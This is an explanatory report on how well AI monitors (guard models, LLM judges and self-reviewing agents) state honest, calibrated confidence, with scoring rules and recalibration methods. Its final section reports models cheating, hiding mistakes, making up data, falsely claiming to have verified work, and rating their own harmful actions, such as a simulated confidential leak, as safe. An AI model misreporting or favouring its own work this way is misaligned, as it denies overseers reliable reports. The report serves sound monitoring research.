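# Getting honest and calibrated confidence reports from AI monitors

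## What a monitor's confidence report is and how it is judged

An AI monitor is an AI system that judges the outputs or actions of an AI system, usually another one but sometimes itself. Companies run monitors because AI systems increasingly work as agents, often faster than people can check them. An agent is a program built on a language model that carries out long tasks by running commands, editing files and using websites. The monitor reads what the agent has done or is about to do and returns a judgment, and other software or a person acts on it. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill et al., 2026), a technical report from the UK AI Security Institute, a government research body, reports that using a language model as the monitor is now common. Such a monitor may review the agent's actions, the reasoning text the agent writes while it works, or both. The Institute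 also tests frontier models, the most capable ones, before their release, and its results indicate that many of the properties that make these models possible to oversee are weakening, some faster than it expected.

### What monitors do

One common job for a monitor is approving the actions of coding agents. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, was designed to ask its user before running a command or changing a file. Users approved 93% of these requests, according to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (2026), and over time they stopped paying close attention to them. The company therefore built a classifier, a second model that reviews actions in the user's place. In August 2026, Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* announced that new sessions on its Pro, Max and Team plans would start in auto mode. It also reported that auto mode had caught more dangerous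 commands than manual review in the company's tests.

OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, has a similar reviewer. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) gives an illustrative snapshot of 10,000 actions from use inside the company. Of these, 9,280 ran inside a sandbox, an environment that limits what the agent can access. The other 720 reached outside it, and each would have interrupted a person under manual approval. The reviewing agent approved 713 of them and denied 7. Codex found a safer way to continue after four of the denials and stopped to ask the user after the other three.

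Other monitors, often called guard models, block harmful replies from chatbots. *ProbGuard* (2026) describes one that estimates a reply's risk from its first few tokens (word fragments), before the chatbot has written the rest. The researchers sampled 16 independent continuations of each opening and used them to construct a target probability for the estimate.

Monitors also grade answers. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Michael, BenShushan et al., 2026) gave 11 models a set of 2,000 questions with answers attached. Half of the answers were deliberately false, and each model was asked how confident it was that the attached answer was correct.

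Other monitors flag cases for people. IT Brief UK described an OpenAI system that reviewed sessions of the company's internal coding agents within 30 minutes of their ending, gave each one a category and a severity level, and alerted staff to the suspicious ones. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) lists the layers of monitoring that the company had by October 2026. In order, they were probes that read a model's internal activations, a model-based reviewer, an investigative agent, an automated investigation and a human response.

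A confidence report is a probability that a monitor states about either the case ("this action is harmful") or its own verdict ("my verdict is right"). For yes-or-no questions, it is easy to convert one to the other. A verdict of "harmless" with confidence 0.95 means a 0.05 probability of harm, and a verdict of "harmful" with confidence 0.75 means a 0.75 probability of harm.

### Why a probability is more useful than a verdict

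Suppose that an agent takes 10,000 actions a day, of which 100 are harmful. A monitor reads each action before it runs and reports the probability that it is harmful, and the system blocks every action with a report above 0.5. One day's reports look like this:

| Report | Actions | Harmful actions among them | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.002 | 9,500 | 19 | allowed |
| 0.05 | 420 | 21 | allowed |
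| 0.75 | 80 | 60 | blocked |

The system stops 60 harmful actions and 20 harmless ones, and lets 40 harmful actions through. If the monitor returned only verdicts, an operator could not tell its 9,920 approvals apart, although an action in the 0.05 group is 25 times as likely to be harmful as one in the 0.002 group. With the probabilities, an operator with enough staff to check 420 approved actions a day can check the 0.05 group and find 21 of the 40 harmful actions that the system missed. Checking 420 approved actions at random would find fewer than two on average. The operator can also move the threshold without building a new monitor, and the right threshold depends on how bad each kind of mistake is.

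Weather forecasters debated this long before AI monitors existed, and much of the vocabulary comes from them. Brown, in *Verification of Precipitation Forecasts*, quotes the meteorologist Allan Murphy, who wrote in 1993 that ignoring uncertainty in forecasts "generally results in the largest possible reduction in quality and value".

### Calibration and informativeness

A monitor is calibrated if, among all the actions to which it gives probability p of being harmful, a share p are harmful. In symbols, let Y be 1 for a harmful action and 0 for a harmless one, and let c be the report. The monitor is calibrated if Pr(Y = 1 | c = p) = p for every value p that it uses. The monitor in the example meets this definition exactly, since 19 out of 9,500 is 0.002, 21 out of 420 is 0.05 and 60 out of 80 is 0.75. We will call it the "graded monitor" because its reports vary with the case.

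A constant monitor that reports 0.01 on every action is also perfectly calibrated, because 100 of the 10,000 actions are harmful. But it is useless, because it blocks nothing and gives nobody a reason to look at one action before another. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (Lin, Lan and colleagues, 2026) notes that any predictor that always reports the overall rate is calibrated but gives no information that distinguishes one case from another. A weather forecast that only repeats the historical average for the date has the same defect.

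The constant monitor lacks informativeness, which is how well reports separate harmful cases from harmless ones. The usual measure is AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). It equals the chance that a randomly chosen harmful action gets a higher report than a randomly chosen harmless one, with ties counting as half. The constant monitor produces only ties, so it gets 0.5, the same as random guessing. The graded monitor gets about 0.90. It falls short of a perfect 1 mostly because 19 harmful actions share a report of 0.002 with 9,481 harmless ones.

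AUROC depends only on the order of the reports. If the graded monitor divided every probability by ten, its AUROC would still be 0.90, but it would report 0.075 for actions with a 75% chance of harm, and the system would block none of them. A confidence measure that only tracks output length can also look predictive when correctness varies with length, as Lin and colleagues point out.

Expected calibration error (ECE) covers what AUROC leaves out. An analyst sorts the reports into bins of similar confidence, finds the gap in each bin between the average report and the observed frequency, and averages the gaps, weighting each bin by its number of cases:

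ECE = Σ (cases in bin ÷ all cases) × |observed frequency − average report|

The graded and constant monitors both have an ECE of zero, so a low ECE doesn't show that a monitor is useful. When harm is rare, ECE can also stay low despite large errors on the most suspicious actions. Suppose the graded monitor reported 0.95 instead of 0.75 on its 80 most suspicious actions, which are the ones the system blocks. It would be off by 20 percentage points on those actions, but they make up only 0.8% of the day's total, so the ECE would be only 0.0016.

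The result also depends on the bins. Lin and colleagues note that changing the number of bins, or switching from bins of equal width to bins with equal numbers of cases, can change which method ranks higher. With ten equally wide bins, the reports of 0.002 and 0.05 fall into the same bin, and opposite errors in the two groups can cancel out. ECE also doesn't show whether the reports are too high or too low, so Michael and colleagues also calculated overconfidence, which is the average stated confidence minus the share of correct answers. Across their tests, the average stated confidence was 88% and the share of correct answers was 79%.

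Lin and colleagues show with a simple case that a monitor can be calibrated about single steps but badly wrong about a whole task. In their example, an agent's task has two steps that must both succeed, and each succeeds half the time. A report of 0.5 at each step is calibrated, and multiplying the two reports suggests that the task will succeed with probability 0.25. But the true probability is 0.5 if the steps always succeed or fail together, and zero if one succeeds exactly when the other fails. Reports about single steps contain no information about how errors are correlated, so a monitor for whole tasks needs labels for whole tasks.

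### Scores that reward the true estimate

A scoring rule combines calibration and informativeness in one number by giving each report a penalty or reward once its label arrives. The best known is the Brier score, the squared difference between the report and the outcome, (p − Y)². It is averaged over all cases, and lower is better. Glenn Brier of the US Weather Bureau introduced it in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability* (1950). He worried that scoring systems led forecasters into "hedging" or "playing the system", forecasting something other than what they thought would occur, and he wanted a score that would give them no reason to do so. His original formula adds the squared errors for rain and for no rain, so it runs from 0 to 2, twice the scale in common use today.

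A few lines of algebra show why the squared error works. Let q be the monitor's true estimate that an action is harmful, and p the probability that it reports. Judged by that estimate, the expected penalty is

q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p²

= p² − 2pq + q

= (p − q)² + q(1 − q).

The term q(1 − q) does not depend on the report. The term (p − q)² is zero when p equals q and positive otherwise. The expected penalty is therefore lowest only when the monitor reports its true estimate.

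Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, call a scoring rule proper if no report has a better expected score than the true estimate, and strictly proper if every other report has a worse one. The Brier score is strictly proper, but some natural alternatives are not. Suppose a monitor reports p when its true estimate of the chance of harm is q, and Y is 1 if harm occurs and 0 otherwise. If the penalty is the distance |p − Y|, its expected value is q + p(1 − 2q). When q is below one half, this is smallest at p = 0, so the best report for an action with a 5% chance of harm is zero. Counting correct verdicts is proper but not strictly proper, because reports of 0.002 and 0.49 both count as "harmless" and receive the same score.

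In a calibrated group with probability p, the average Brier score is p(1 − p). Over a day, the graded monitor's squared errors add up to about 19 in the 0.002 group, 20 in the 0.05 group and 15 in the 0.75 group. The total is 54 over 10,000 actions, so its Brier score is 0.0054. The constant monitor's score is 0.01 × 0.99 = 0.0099.

The gap between these numbers measures what the graded monitor gains by telling cases apart. Murphy showed in 1973 how to split the Brier score into a term for miscalibration, a term for resolution (how far the groups' frequencies differ from the overall rate) and a term that depends only on the overall rate. Both monitors have zero miscalibration and the same overall-rate term, 0.0099. Resolution lowers the graded monitor's score by 0.0045, and 97% of that reduction comes from the 80 actions with a report of 0.75.

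Brier also warned forecasters that they would fool nobody but themselves by "putting down only zeros and unities" when their skill did not justify it. In the example, a rounding monitor that reported 1 on the same 80 actions and 0 on all the others would lead to the same blocks as the graded monitor, but its Brier score would be 0.0060, because each of its 60 errors would incur the full penalty of 1.

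The logarithmic score is another strictly proper rule. Its penalty is minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the report assigned to what happened. A report of 0.75 receives a penalty of 0.29 if the action proves harmful and 1.39 if it does not. A report of zero on a harmful action receives an infinite penalty.

| Monitor | Correct verdicts | ECE | AUROC | Brier score | Logarithmic penalty |
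|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Graded | 99.4% | 0 | 0.90 | 0.0054 | 0.027 |
| Constant 0.01 | 99.0% | 0 | 0.50 | 0.0099 | 0.056 |
| Rounding to 0 or 1 | 99.4% | 0.0060 | 0.80 | 0.0060 | infinite |

The choice between the Brier and logarithmic scores matters most for rare harms. Rounding an estimate of 0.002 down to zero adds only 0.000004 to the expected Brier penalty, so the Brier score gives little incentive to get small probabilities right. The logarithmic score gives a strong incentive, but a single mistaken label on a case with an extreme report can outweigh thousands of good reports.

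Brier scores from different sets of cases are hard to compare. A monitor that always reports the overall rate of harmful actions scores 0.25 on a test in which half the actions are harmful. The same approach scores 0.0099 on the agent's ordinary day, although it is no more skillful there. Forecasters often correct for this with a skill score, which is the fraction by which a forecast reduces a reference forecast's penalty. The graded monitor's skill score is about 46% relative to the constant monitor. Gneiting and Raftery caution that skill scores are generally improper even when the underlying score is proper, though for the Brier score the advantage of a false report becomes negligible as the number of forecasts grows. It is therefore safer to use a skill score to describe a monitor than to train one.

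### Honesty and the ways a report can go wrong

An honest report gives the system's own estimate, regardless of the report's consequences. A monitor can be honest but poorly calibrated if its estimates are poor. It can also be dishonest but perfectly calibrated, as the constant monitor would be if it could tell the 80 most suspicious actions from the rest but still reported 0.01 for all of them. Honesty is harder to check than calibration, because labels let us compare a report with the outcome but not with the system's internal estimate.

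A strictly proper score makes honest reporting the best strategy only if the report affects nothing but the score and every case receives a correct label. Even then, a monitor with poor self-knowledge may report 0.75 on cases that turn out to be harmful only half the time. It may also give its own work a lower probability of harm than the same work from another source. Its rewards may favor a false report, for example if training penalizes every blocked action that a user complains about but not missed harms. Labels may be missing, because blocked actions never run and most approved ones go unreviewed. The report may change the outcome, as when a warning leads an operator to fix the fault and prevent the predicted harm. Finally, the labels may be wrong, in which case the monitor scores best by forecasting the reviewer's verdict, even where that differs from the probability of harm.

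## Guard models and AI judges: how far stated confidence departs from accuracy

Most measurements of the gap between a monitor's confidence and its accuracy come from guard models, which classify a chatbot's inputs or replies as safe or unsafe, and AI judges, which grade answers or pick the better of two. The size of the gap depends partly on how researchers obtain the confidence estimate.

### Three ways to read a confidence

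The simplest way to get a confidence report is to prompt the monitor for a verdict and the probability that it is right, then have a program read the number from the reply. This works with any model, including those whose makers hide the internals, but the numbers are coarse. In the tests by Michael and colleagues, ordinary chat models gave a multiple of 5% in 91.4% of their reports on one task, against 61.1% for reasoning models, which write out a long chain of thought before answering. *Evaluation Pitfalls and Sparsity Limitations in LLM-based Confidence Estimates for Classification* (2026) proposes a remedy that takes little extra computation: weighting each digit the model could have written by the probability the model gave it. This produced a 2.3-point improvement in a measure of how well confidence identifies the answers to reject.

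The second way uses those token probabilities directly. A language model gives every possible next token a score, called a logit. Suppose that a guard answers either "safe" or "unsafe", and let d be the score of "unsafe" minus the score of "safe". If we ignore all other tokens, the probability of "unsafe" is

p = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−d)).

A difference of 0 gives 0.5, a difference of 2 gives 0.88 and a difference of 4 gives 0.98.

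The token probability of a verdict is a poor measure of confidence when the monitor reasons in writing first. The reasoning has usually settled the answer before the verdict, so the probability mostly shows whether the verdict follows from that reasoning. *When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?* (2026) found that 99.8% of a reasoning guard's scores were at zero or one. If an operator could tolerate false alarms on only 1% of harmless traffic, the guard would keep about a tenth of its recall, the share of harmful cases it catches. In the same study, a guard that gave only a label had an ECE of 4.3%.

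The third way is a linear probe. For every token a language model reads or writes, each layer produces a long list of numbers called activations. A researcher runs the judge on thousands of cases with known answers, saves the activations h at the last token, and fits weights w and a constant b so that w·h + b predicts whether the verdict was right. In *Calibrating LLM Judges*, Radharapu, Saxena and colleagues (2025) chose the weights that gave the lowest Brier score, and a middle layer worked best. The method leaves the judge unchanged, but it needs labels and access to the judge's internals, and a retrained judge may need a new probe.

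Researchers often compare these methods with repeated sampling, in which the monitor judges the same case perhaps ten times and its confidence is the share of runs that agree. This takes ten times as much compute. It also measures consistency rather than accuracy, so a monitor that makes the same mistake every time gets a confidence of 100%.

### Guard models in 2024

*On Calibration of LLM-Based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation* (Liu, Huang and colleagues, 2024) tested nine openly available guards on 12 benchmarks, using token probabilities as the measure of confidence. The lowest average expected calibration error (ECE) was 14.4% on users' prompts, for WildGuard, and 11.4% on chatbots' replies, for MD-Judge. The highest was about 28% on both tasks. Llama Guard, Llama Guard 3 and WildGuard gave most of their verdicts with 90 to 100% confidence, a pattern of overconfidence that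 MD-Judge and the two Aegis guards did not show.

ECE varies widely around these averages. WildGuard's was 4.4% on one set of prompts and 33.8% on another. It also varied with the chatbot whose replies WildGuard was judging, from 9.2% for Qwen to 37.3% for Koala. Each of these two chatbots supplied only about 60 replies, so some of the difference may be chance.

The study's most striking result is that WildGuard had an F1 score of 92.8% but an ECE of 34.9% on jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a chatbot's safety training. F1 combines recall with the share of flagged cases that are harmful. Liu and colleagues conclude that a guard can classify well and still give unreliable probabilities. They are right, but overconfidence can explain at most 13.4 points of the ECE, because an F1 of 92.8% implies that at least 86.6% of the verdicts were correct. The rest must come from verdicts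 that were right more often than WildGuard's confidence implied, unless the researchers scored F1 and ECE against different labels.

Very simple tests make some of the causes easier to see. When the whole prompt was a single space, WildGuard gave "safe" a probability of 99.5%. Liu and colleagues also asked three versions of Llama Guard to judge a blank reply. The guards gave "safe" an average probability of about 63% when the user's prompt was harmless, but 16 to 29% when it was harmful, so they were partly judging the prompt.

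Newer guards can make the same mistake. In *Safety Reconstructed*, Lek, Mălan and colleagues (2026) paired each of 250 safe replies with a harmless prompt and then with a harmful one. With the harmful prompt, the share of replies that Qwen3Guard classified as unsafe rose by 42 percentage points. The share hardly changed for ShieldGemma and NemoGuard, which have separate instructions for judging prompts and replies.

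### AI judges

Tian, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Overconfidence in LLM-as-a-Judge*, gave 14 judges the 350 answer pairs of JudgeBench. In each pair, one answer is correct and the other contains a subtle error. These are some of the results when the judges stated their own confidence:

| Judge | Accuracy | ECE | Accuracy plus ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-235B | 77.4% | 11.8% | 89.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 64.3% | 18.0% | 82.3% |
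| GPT-4.1 | 63.1% | 26.4% | 89.5% |
| GPT-4o | 49.7% | 39.3% | 89.0% |
| Mistral-Nemo | 20.3% | 74.2% | 94.5% |

We calculated the last column by adding each judge's accuracy and ECE. The sum equals the judge's average confidence if the judge is overconfident at every level; otherwise, its average confidence is lower. For 13 of the 14 judges, the sum is between 82% and 95%, although accuracy ranges from 20% to 77%. The judges probably stated similar confidence regardless of their accuracy, and most of the difference in ECE comes from differences in accuracy. Six of them scored below the 50% expected from guessing between two answers. They may have favored the wrong answers, or the scoring may have counted more than a simple choice.

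Changing how confidence was measured did not fix the miscalibration. GPT-4o's expected calibration error (ECE) was 39% when it stated a number, 45% with token probabilities and 47% with ten samples. For Mistral-Nemo, stated numbers were the worst calibrated of the three.

Linear probes did better, at least on data like those that trained them. Radharapu and colleagues trained their probes on a large collection of judging tasks and then tried them on two other benchmarks. This table gives the ECE for two of their judges:

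| Test set | Llama 70B, stated | Llama 70B, probe | Llama 8B, stated | Llama 8B, probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Held-out correctness tasks from the training collection | 13.1% | 2.5% | 17.4% | 7.5% |
| JudgeBench | 14.5% | 7.7% | 18.8% | 11.9% |
| RewardBench | 4.5% | 6.7% | 3.8% | 14.5% |

RewardBench is easier, and the judges were usually right on it, so their habitually high confidence happened to match their accuracy. The probes' estimates remained conservative. Radharapu and colleagues argue that this suits uses where a confident mistake would do serious harm, but a 75% from the probe still corresponded to a different accuracy on each test.

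The probes also added little information about which verdicts were right. On JudgeBench, their AUROC for separating right verdicts from wrong ones ranged from 0.52 to 0.71, depending on the judge. The best result was for Qwen 32B, whose stated confidence had already reached 0.69. The probe mostly lowered confidence to a realistic level without catching many more mistakes.

Stated confidence was often the second-best method in that study, ahead of repeated sampling. But *Benchmarking Uncertainty Calibration in Large Language Model Long-Form Question Answering* (2026) found that, for whole answers, agreement across repeated samples was the most reliable method, and stated confidence was biased and only weakly related to correctness. An operator therefore can't rely on a general ranking and has to compare the methods on the cases the monitor will handle.

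### Hard cases and easy cases

Difficulty explains much of this variation. Michael and colleagues showed this with a test called LifeEval, in a study with preregistered main analyses. The test gives a model a person's sex and current age, and the model guesses the age at death and states the probability that the guess is within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years of the truth. US life tables give the actual probability for any guess, so the researchers could vary the difficulty without changing the kind of question.

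For the one-year range, the models' average confidence was 34.2%, but the actual probability was 9.6%. For the 20-year range, they were underconfident, with an average confidence of 80.5% when the actual probability was 92.0%. The actual probability rose by 82 points between the two ranges, but stated confidence rose by only 46. Psychologists have known about this "hard-easy effect" in people since the 1970s. It appears whenever confidence changes less with difficulty than accuracy does.

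The effect was much weaker in the five reasoning models. Their average ECE on LifeEval was 3.7%, compared with 15.0% for the six chat models. The correlation between stated and actual probability was 0.94 for the reasoning models and 0.48 for the chat models. The models may have seen the life tables in training, so the result may not hold as well on other tasks.

Because of the hard-easy effect, a calibration test full of easy cases can be misleading. A monitor may look well calibrated on average when most cases are obvious attacks or obviously harmless requests, yet still be overconfident about the subtle cases that most need a second look.

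### Temperature scaling and contextual calibration

If a monitor's errors are regular, an operator can correct its reports without retraining it. The most common method is temperature scaling, which takes four steps:

1. Collect labeled cases that played no part in the guard's training.
2. Record the score difference d for each case.
3. Divide every d by the same number T, turn the results into probabilities, and find the T that gives the lowest logarithmic penalty.
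4. Use that T for all later cases.

With T = 2, a logit difference of 4 becomes 2, and a 98% probability of harm becomes 88%. A T above 1 moves every report toward 50%, and a T below 1 moves every report away from 50%. No report crosses 50% and the order of the cases stays the same, so temperature scaling changes neither the verdicts nor the AUROC. It can work very well when the guard's scores vary smoothly. In *When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?*, a single temperature cut the label-only guard's ECE from 4.3% to 1.5%.

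Contextual calibration needs no labeled examples. The operator gives the guard an empty input, such as a space, and treats any preference for "safe" or "unsafe" as bias. For each real case, the operator divides the probabilities of "safe" and "unsafe" by their values for the empty input, then rescales the results to sum to one. WildGuard gave the blank prompt a 99.5% probability of being safe, so the correction multiplies the odds of "unsafe" by 199 (99.5/0.5). This raises a 5% probability of "unsafe" to 91%.

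Put in terms of d, temperature scaling multiplies the score difference by a constant and contextual calibration adds one. Neither did much for the average guard tested by Liu and colleagues, and both could do damage. Average ECE changed as follows:

| Guard and task | Uncorrected | Temperature scaling | Contextual calibration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 2, prompts | 22.9% | 22.2% | 20.0% |
| WildGuard, prompts | 14.4% | 14.0% | 24.1% |
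| Llama Guard, replies | 22.7% | 19.4% | 19.1% |
| MD-Judge, replies | 11.4% | 14.5% | 33.3% |

Temperature scaling helped eight of the nine guards on replies, usually by two or three points. The exception, MD-Judge, had not been especially overconfident before. Contextual calibration helped five of the six guards on prompts, but the average overstates the benefit. Two of the seven prompt sets contain only harmful cases, and any correction that pushes reports toward "unsafe" scores well on those. WildGuard's ECE fell from 6.3% to 0.1% on one of these sets but rose from 33.8% to 58.7% on a set where most prompts were harmless.

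Liu and colleagues first fitted the temperature T on one set of 450 prompts and used that value for every test. When they instead fitted T on 100 cases from the same source as the test, the expected calibration error (ECE) fell further.

### Why a correction can fail on new kinds of case

A correction of this type replaces each reported confidence with a fixed value, so it works only while a given report corresponds to the same accuracy. Suppose a judge is right 70% of the time when it reports 90% confidence on mathematics problems, so the operator corrects 90% to 70%. If the judge then moves to simple factual questions, where its 90% reports are right 95% of the time, the correction increases the error from 5 percentage points to 25.

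Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify*, measured how often this happens. Thirteen judges stated the probability that an answer was correct in eight domains, including mathematics, computer code and summaries, with 40 answers in each. The researchers fitted a correction in one domain and tested it in another, for a total of 1,176 transfers. Besides temperature scaling they tried Platt scaling, which both multiplies the score difference and adds a constant. For the eight main judges, these are the shares of transfers in which the correction made the Brier score worse:

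| Correction | Fitted in another domain | Fitted on 16 labels from the new domain |
|---|---|---|
| Temperature scaling | 13% | 9% |
| Platt scaling | 34% | 12% |

The 34% and 9% results that Afrin and Shihab emphasize differ in method as well as in the source of the labels. With temperature scaling alone, the 16 local labels made only a small difference, and the uncertainty ranges overlap widely. Platt scaling gained much more from them, probably because its added constant otherwise carries the judge's overall accuracy in the old domain into the new one.

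Corrections fitted in another domain were riskier for better judges, whose original confidence reports needed less correction. Among four stronger judges, Platt scaling from another domain made the reports worse in 55% of transfers. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, it worsened the average Brier score from 0.232 to about 0.284. Platt scaling with 16 labels from the target domain improved the score to about 0.180 and harmed none of the 56 transfers, though this result covers only one judge. Each test used only 24 answers, so the averages are more reliable than any single transfer result.

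Afrin and Shihab prove that if an operator has no labels from the new domain, no method is guaranteed to repair the reports without further assumptions. For example, if every case in the new domain looks identical to the judge, the unlabeled data are the same whether a quarter or three quarters of the answers are right. Any method must therefore produce the same probability q in both situations, and q must be off by at least 0.25 in at least one of them.

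A better Brier score also doesn't guarantee better decisions. Afrin and Shihab considered a system that accepts an answer when confidence is at least 50% and otherwise abstains. Platt scaling moved many confidence reports below 50%, so the share of accepted answers fell from 74% to 37%, and the average loss per decision rose from 0.507 to 0.728. An operator who recalibrates a monitor needs to set its threshold again.

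Another approach is to build calibration into the guard's training. *UniGuard* (2026) describes a small guard trained with a penalty for badly calibrated confidence. The researchers chose a confidence threshold on development data and tried it on unfamiliar inputs, including those from agents. The threshold carried over better when the guard had been trained with the penalty. Without it, the guard's automatic decisions were accurate, but it made far fewer of them and deferred the rest.

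### Frontier models and guards in 2026

Some of the older results no longer describe the best models. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google on 200 private multiple-choice questions, three times each. The questions covered spatial reasoning, exact calculation, recall of particular words from books, and facts that a model could not know, such as the color of a certain kiosk on a certain day. One human volunteer also answered the questions, with internet access and a minute for each.

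| Respondent | Accuracy | Brier score | Brier score for always stating that accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 76.0% | 0.103 | 0.182 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 82.7% | 0.103 | 0.143 |
| Human volunteer | 70.5% | 0.105 | 0.208 |
| GPT-5 Standard | 76.6% | 0.117 | 0.179 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 57.8% | 0.251 | 0.244 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 55.3% | 0.367 | 0.247 |

Five of the 15 models scored worse than 0.1875, the expected score for guessing at random and always reporting 25%. That score is harder to beat than it sounds, because random guesses are usually wrong and a low confidence report fits them well. The last column is a fairer standard. We calculated it from the published accuracies, and it is equivalent to the constant monitor's score in the earlier example. Most of the models beat it, but Flash-Lite was far worse, and Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro were close to it. The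 volunteer improved on it by half, slightly more than Claude Opus 4.6 did.

The larger models improved quickly from one version to the next. Claude Opus went from 0.191 in version 4.1 to 0.149 in 4.5 and 0.103 in 4.6, and Gemini Pro went from 0.213 to 0.103. But Flash-Lite, the worst of all, was also among Google's newest models at the time, so a newer model isn't necessarily better.

Frontier models can be overconfident or underconfident, so an operator can't assume even the direction of the error on a new task. Claude Opus 4.6 was underconfident in all four categories of ConfidenceBench. But *Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know?* (Nel, 2025) asked five models about 300 real events that took place after their training, and all five were overconfident, including Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2.

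Both studies asked models about their own answers to questions, which differs from monitoring. Afrin and Shihab's results for Claude Sonnet 4.5 are closer to monitoring, and less encouraging. The model's Brier score of 0.232 was only slightly better than the 0.25 it would have received for reporting 50% every time. Some of that error may come from the labels, because two of the eight domains tested correctness roughly, by word overlap with a reference answer.

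Specialized guard models have not shown the same progress. Lek and colleagues compared 13 of them on seven benchmarks, with these results for five:

| Guard | ECE | Logarithmic penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 (2024) | 9.5% | 0.47 |
| WildGuard (2024) | 10.9% | 0.48 |
| Llama Guard 4 (2025) | 12.7% | 1.69 |
| Qwen3Guard 8B (2025) | 13.8% | 0.48 |
| LLaDA-Guard (2026) | 8.8% | 0.33 |

A guard that always reported 50% would have a logarithmic penalty of 0.69. Llama Guard 4's penalty is more than twice that, which means it made some mistakes with extreme confidence.

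The researchers designed LLaDA-Guard themselves. Most guards read a text and predict its label, whereas LLaDA-Guard estimates how probable the text would be if it were safe and if it were unsafe, and uses the difference as its score. Its training therefore draws on every word, not only the label. It had the lowest average ECE of the 13, but Llama Guard 3 was better calibrated on two of the seven benchmarks, one of which consists entirely of harmless prompts that look dangerous.

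Qwen3Guard was the best of the 13 at ranking unsafe cases above safe ones. An operator who replaced Llama Guard 3 with it would catch more harmful cases for the same number of false alarms, at least on tests like these. But the operator would get less reliable probabilities and would have to recalibrate them on local cases.

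## Models that report on their own work: self-attribution bias and confessions

The judges in the previous section mostly graded text from other sources. Operators also ask models about their own work, because a model that has just finished a task has the details in its context and a follow-up question takes little extra compute. For example, a coding agent may state whether its change works or rate the risk of the command it is about to run.

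Such reports are often too favorable. METR (2026), which evaluates frontier models, noted in June that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol tended to cheat and conceal misbehavior. In September, Constantin's *Not solved* (2026) reported that OpenAI had disclosed six cases of its models hiding mistakes and making up data. The newest models do better. For the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI used coding tasks that it chose because they tempt models to make false statements in their final message, such as claiming to have verified something. Sol made such statements four times as often as GPT-6 Astra. When the search tool was unavailable, Sol failed to mention this ten times as often as Astra.

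A model may report too favorably on its own work because of how the question is presented, or because its training rewarded answers that only looked successful. These causes need different remedies.

### Self-attribution bias

Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Attribution Bias*, kept an action the same and changed where it appeared in the conversation. They define self-attribution bias as a tendency to rate an action as safer or more correct when the conversation implies that the model itself took it. They compared three formats:

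| Format | Where the action appears | When the model rates it |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | In a user's message in a new conversation | In its reply |
| Previous turn | In the model's own earlier message | After a follow-up question |
| Same turn | In the model's current message | Later in the same message |

The researchers tested ten models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI on four sets of tasks. In the first, the models wrote patches (changes to a program) for real software issues, and the projects' own tests showed whether each patch worked. In the second, the researchers planted comments in the code that looked like notes from its maintainers but asked for something unsafe, such as an insecure command, and kept only the patches in which the model complied. The third set contained 200 ready-made scenarios of computer use, half of them involving phishing or scam emails. In the fourth, an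 assistant that handled a company's email was threatened with replacement and could leak confidential documents.

On the software issues, the baseline ratings had an AUROC of 0.99 for separating patches that passed the tests from those that failed. AUROC fell to 0.92 in the previous-turn format and 0.89 in the same-turn one. In the same-turn format, a failing patch gets a better rating than a passing one in about 11 out of 100 pairs, compared with 1 in the baseline.

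The effect on decisions was sometimes larger. In one setting, models were five times as likely to approve a patch that followed the planted instructions when the format implied that the patch was their own. In the email simulation, Claude Opus 4 sometimes rated the risk of a real document leak 9 or 10 out of 10 in the baseline but 0 when the leak appeared as its own action. Large changes in the opposite direction were five to ten times less common. Every model showed the bias on some tasks but not all.

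Khullar and colleagues found that when models rated their own patches, the ratings of incorrect patches rose more than those of correct ones. If every rating had risen by two points, the order of the ratings would have stayed the same, and an operator could have subtracted the two points. Corrections such as temperature scaling can't restore the information that this bias removes, because they preserve the order of the cases.

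Telling the model who wrote a patch and giving it more room to reason also look like weak remedies. When the patch was shown in a user's message, average ratings typically stayed within half a point of each other, whether the prompt named the model itself, another model or no author. Where the action appears in the conversation therefore matters much more than a statement such as "you wrote this". The researchers also varied how much Claude Sonnet 4 could reason before rating risky code, and found no consistent change in the bias.

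Khullar and colleagues compare the bias to the way people defend a choice once they have made it, but the study doesn't establish the cause. A preference for the model's own writing style can't explain the bias, since the text was the same in every format.

### Why tests on fixed examples miss the bias

Developers usually test a monitor on a fixed collection of actions, which takes few resources and lets them compare monitors on the same cases. To test the previous-turn format, they insert each action into the conversation as if the monitor had written it. On the software issues, this kind of test gave an AUROC of 0.99, as good as the baseline. The bias appeared mainly when the model rated a patch it had actually written.

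Suppose a developer finds in such a test that blocking every action rated 5 or higher for risk catches 95% of harmful actions. Once the monitor is in use, it rates its own actions, and it gives a 2 to some harmful ones that it would otherwise have given a 9. The threshold now catches fewer than 95% of harmful actions, a drop that the test did not reveal.

The 0.99 comes from Claude Sonnet 4 rating GPT-5's patches, while the lower figures come from GPT-5 rating its own, so the gap may partly reflect the change of rater. Khullar and colleagues address this with a wider comparison in which many models rated one another's patches. The increases in ratings were concentrated where a model rated its own patches. Fixed examples don't always hide the bias, since ratings still shifted on the 200 computer-use scenarios, which were all ready-made.

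The best remedy is to copy the transcript and the proposed action into a new conversation and ask for the rating there. This takes more computation, because a follow-up question in the same conversation can reuse the server's earlier work on the transcript. A developer who asks in the same conversation to save computation should test the monitor on actions that the monitor itself generated.

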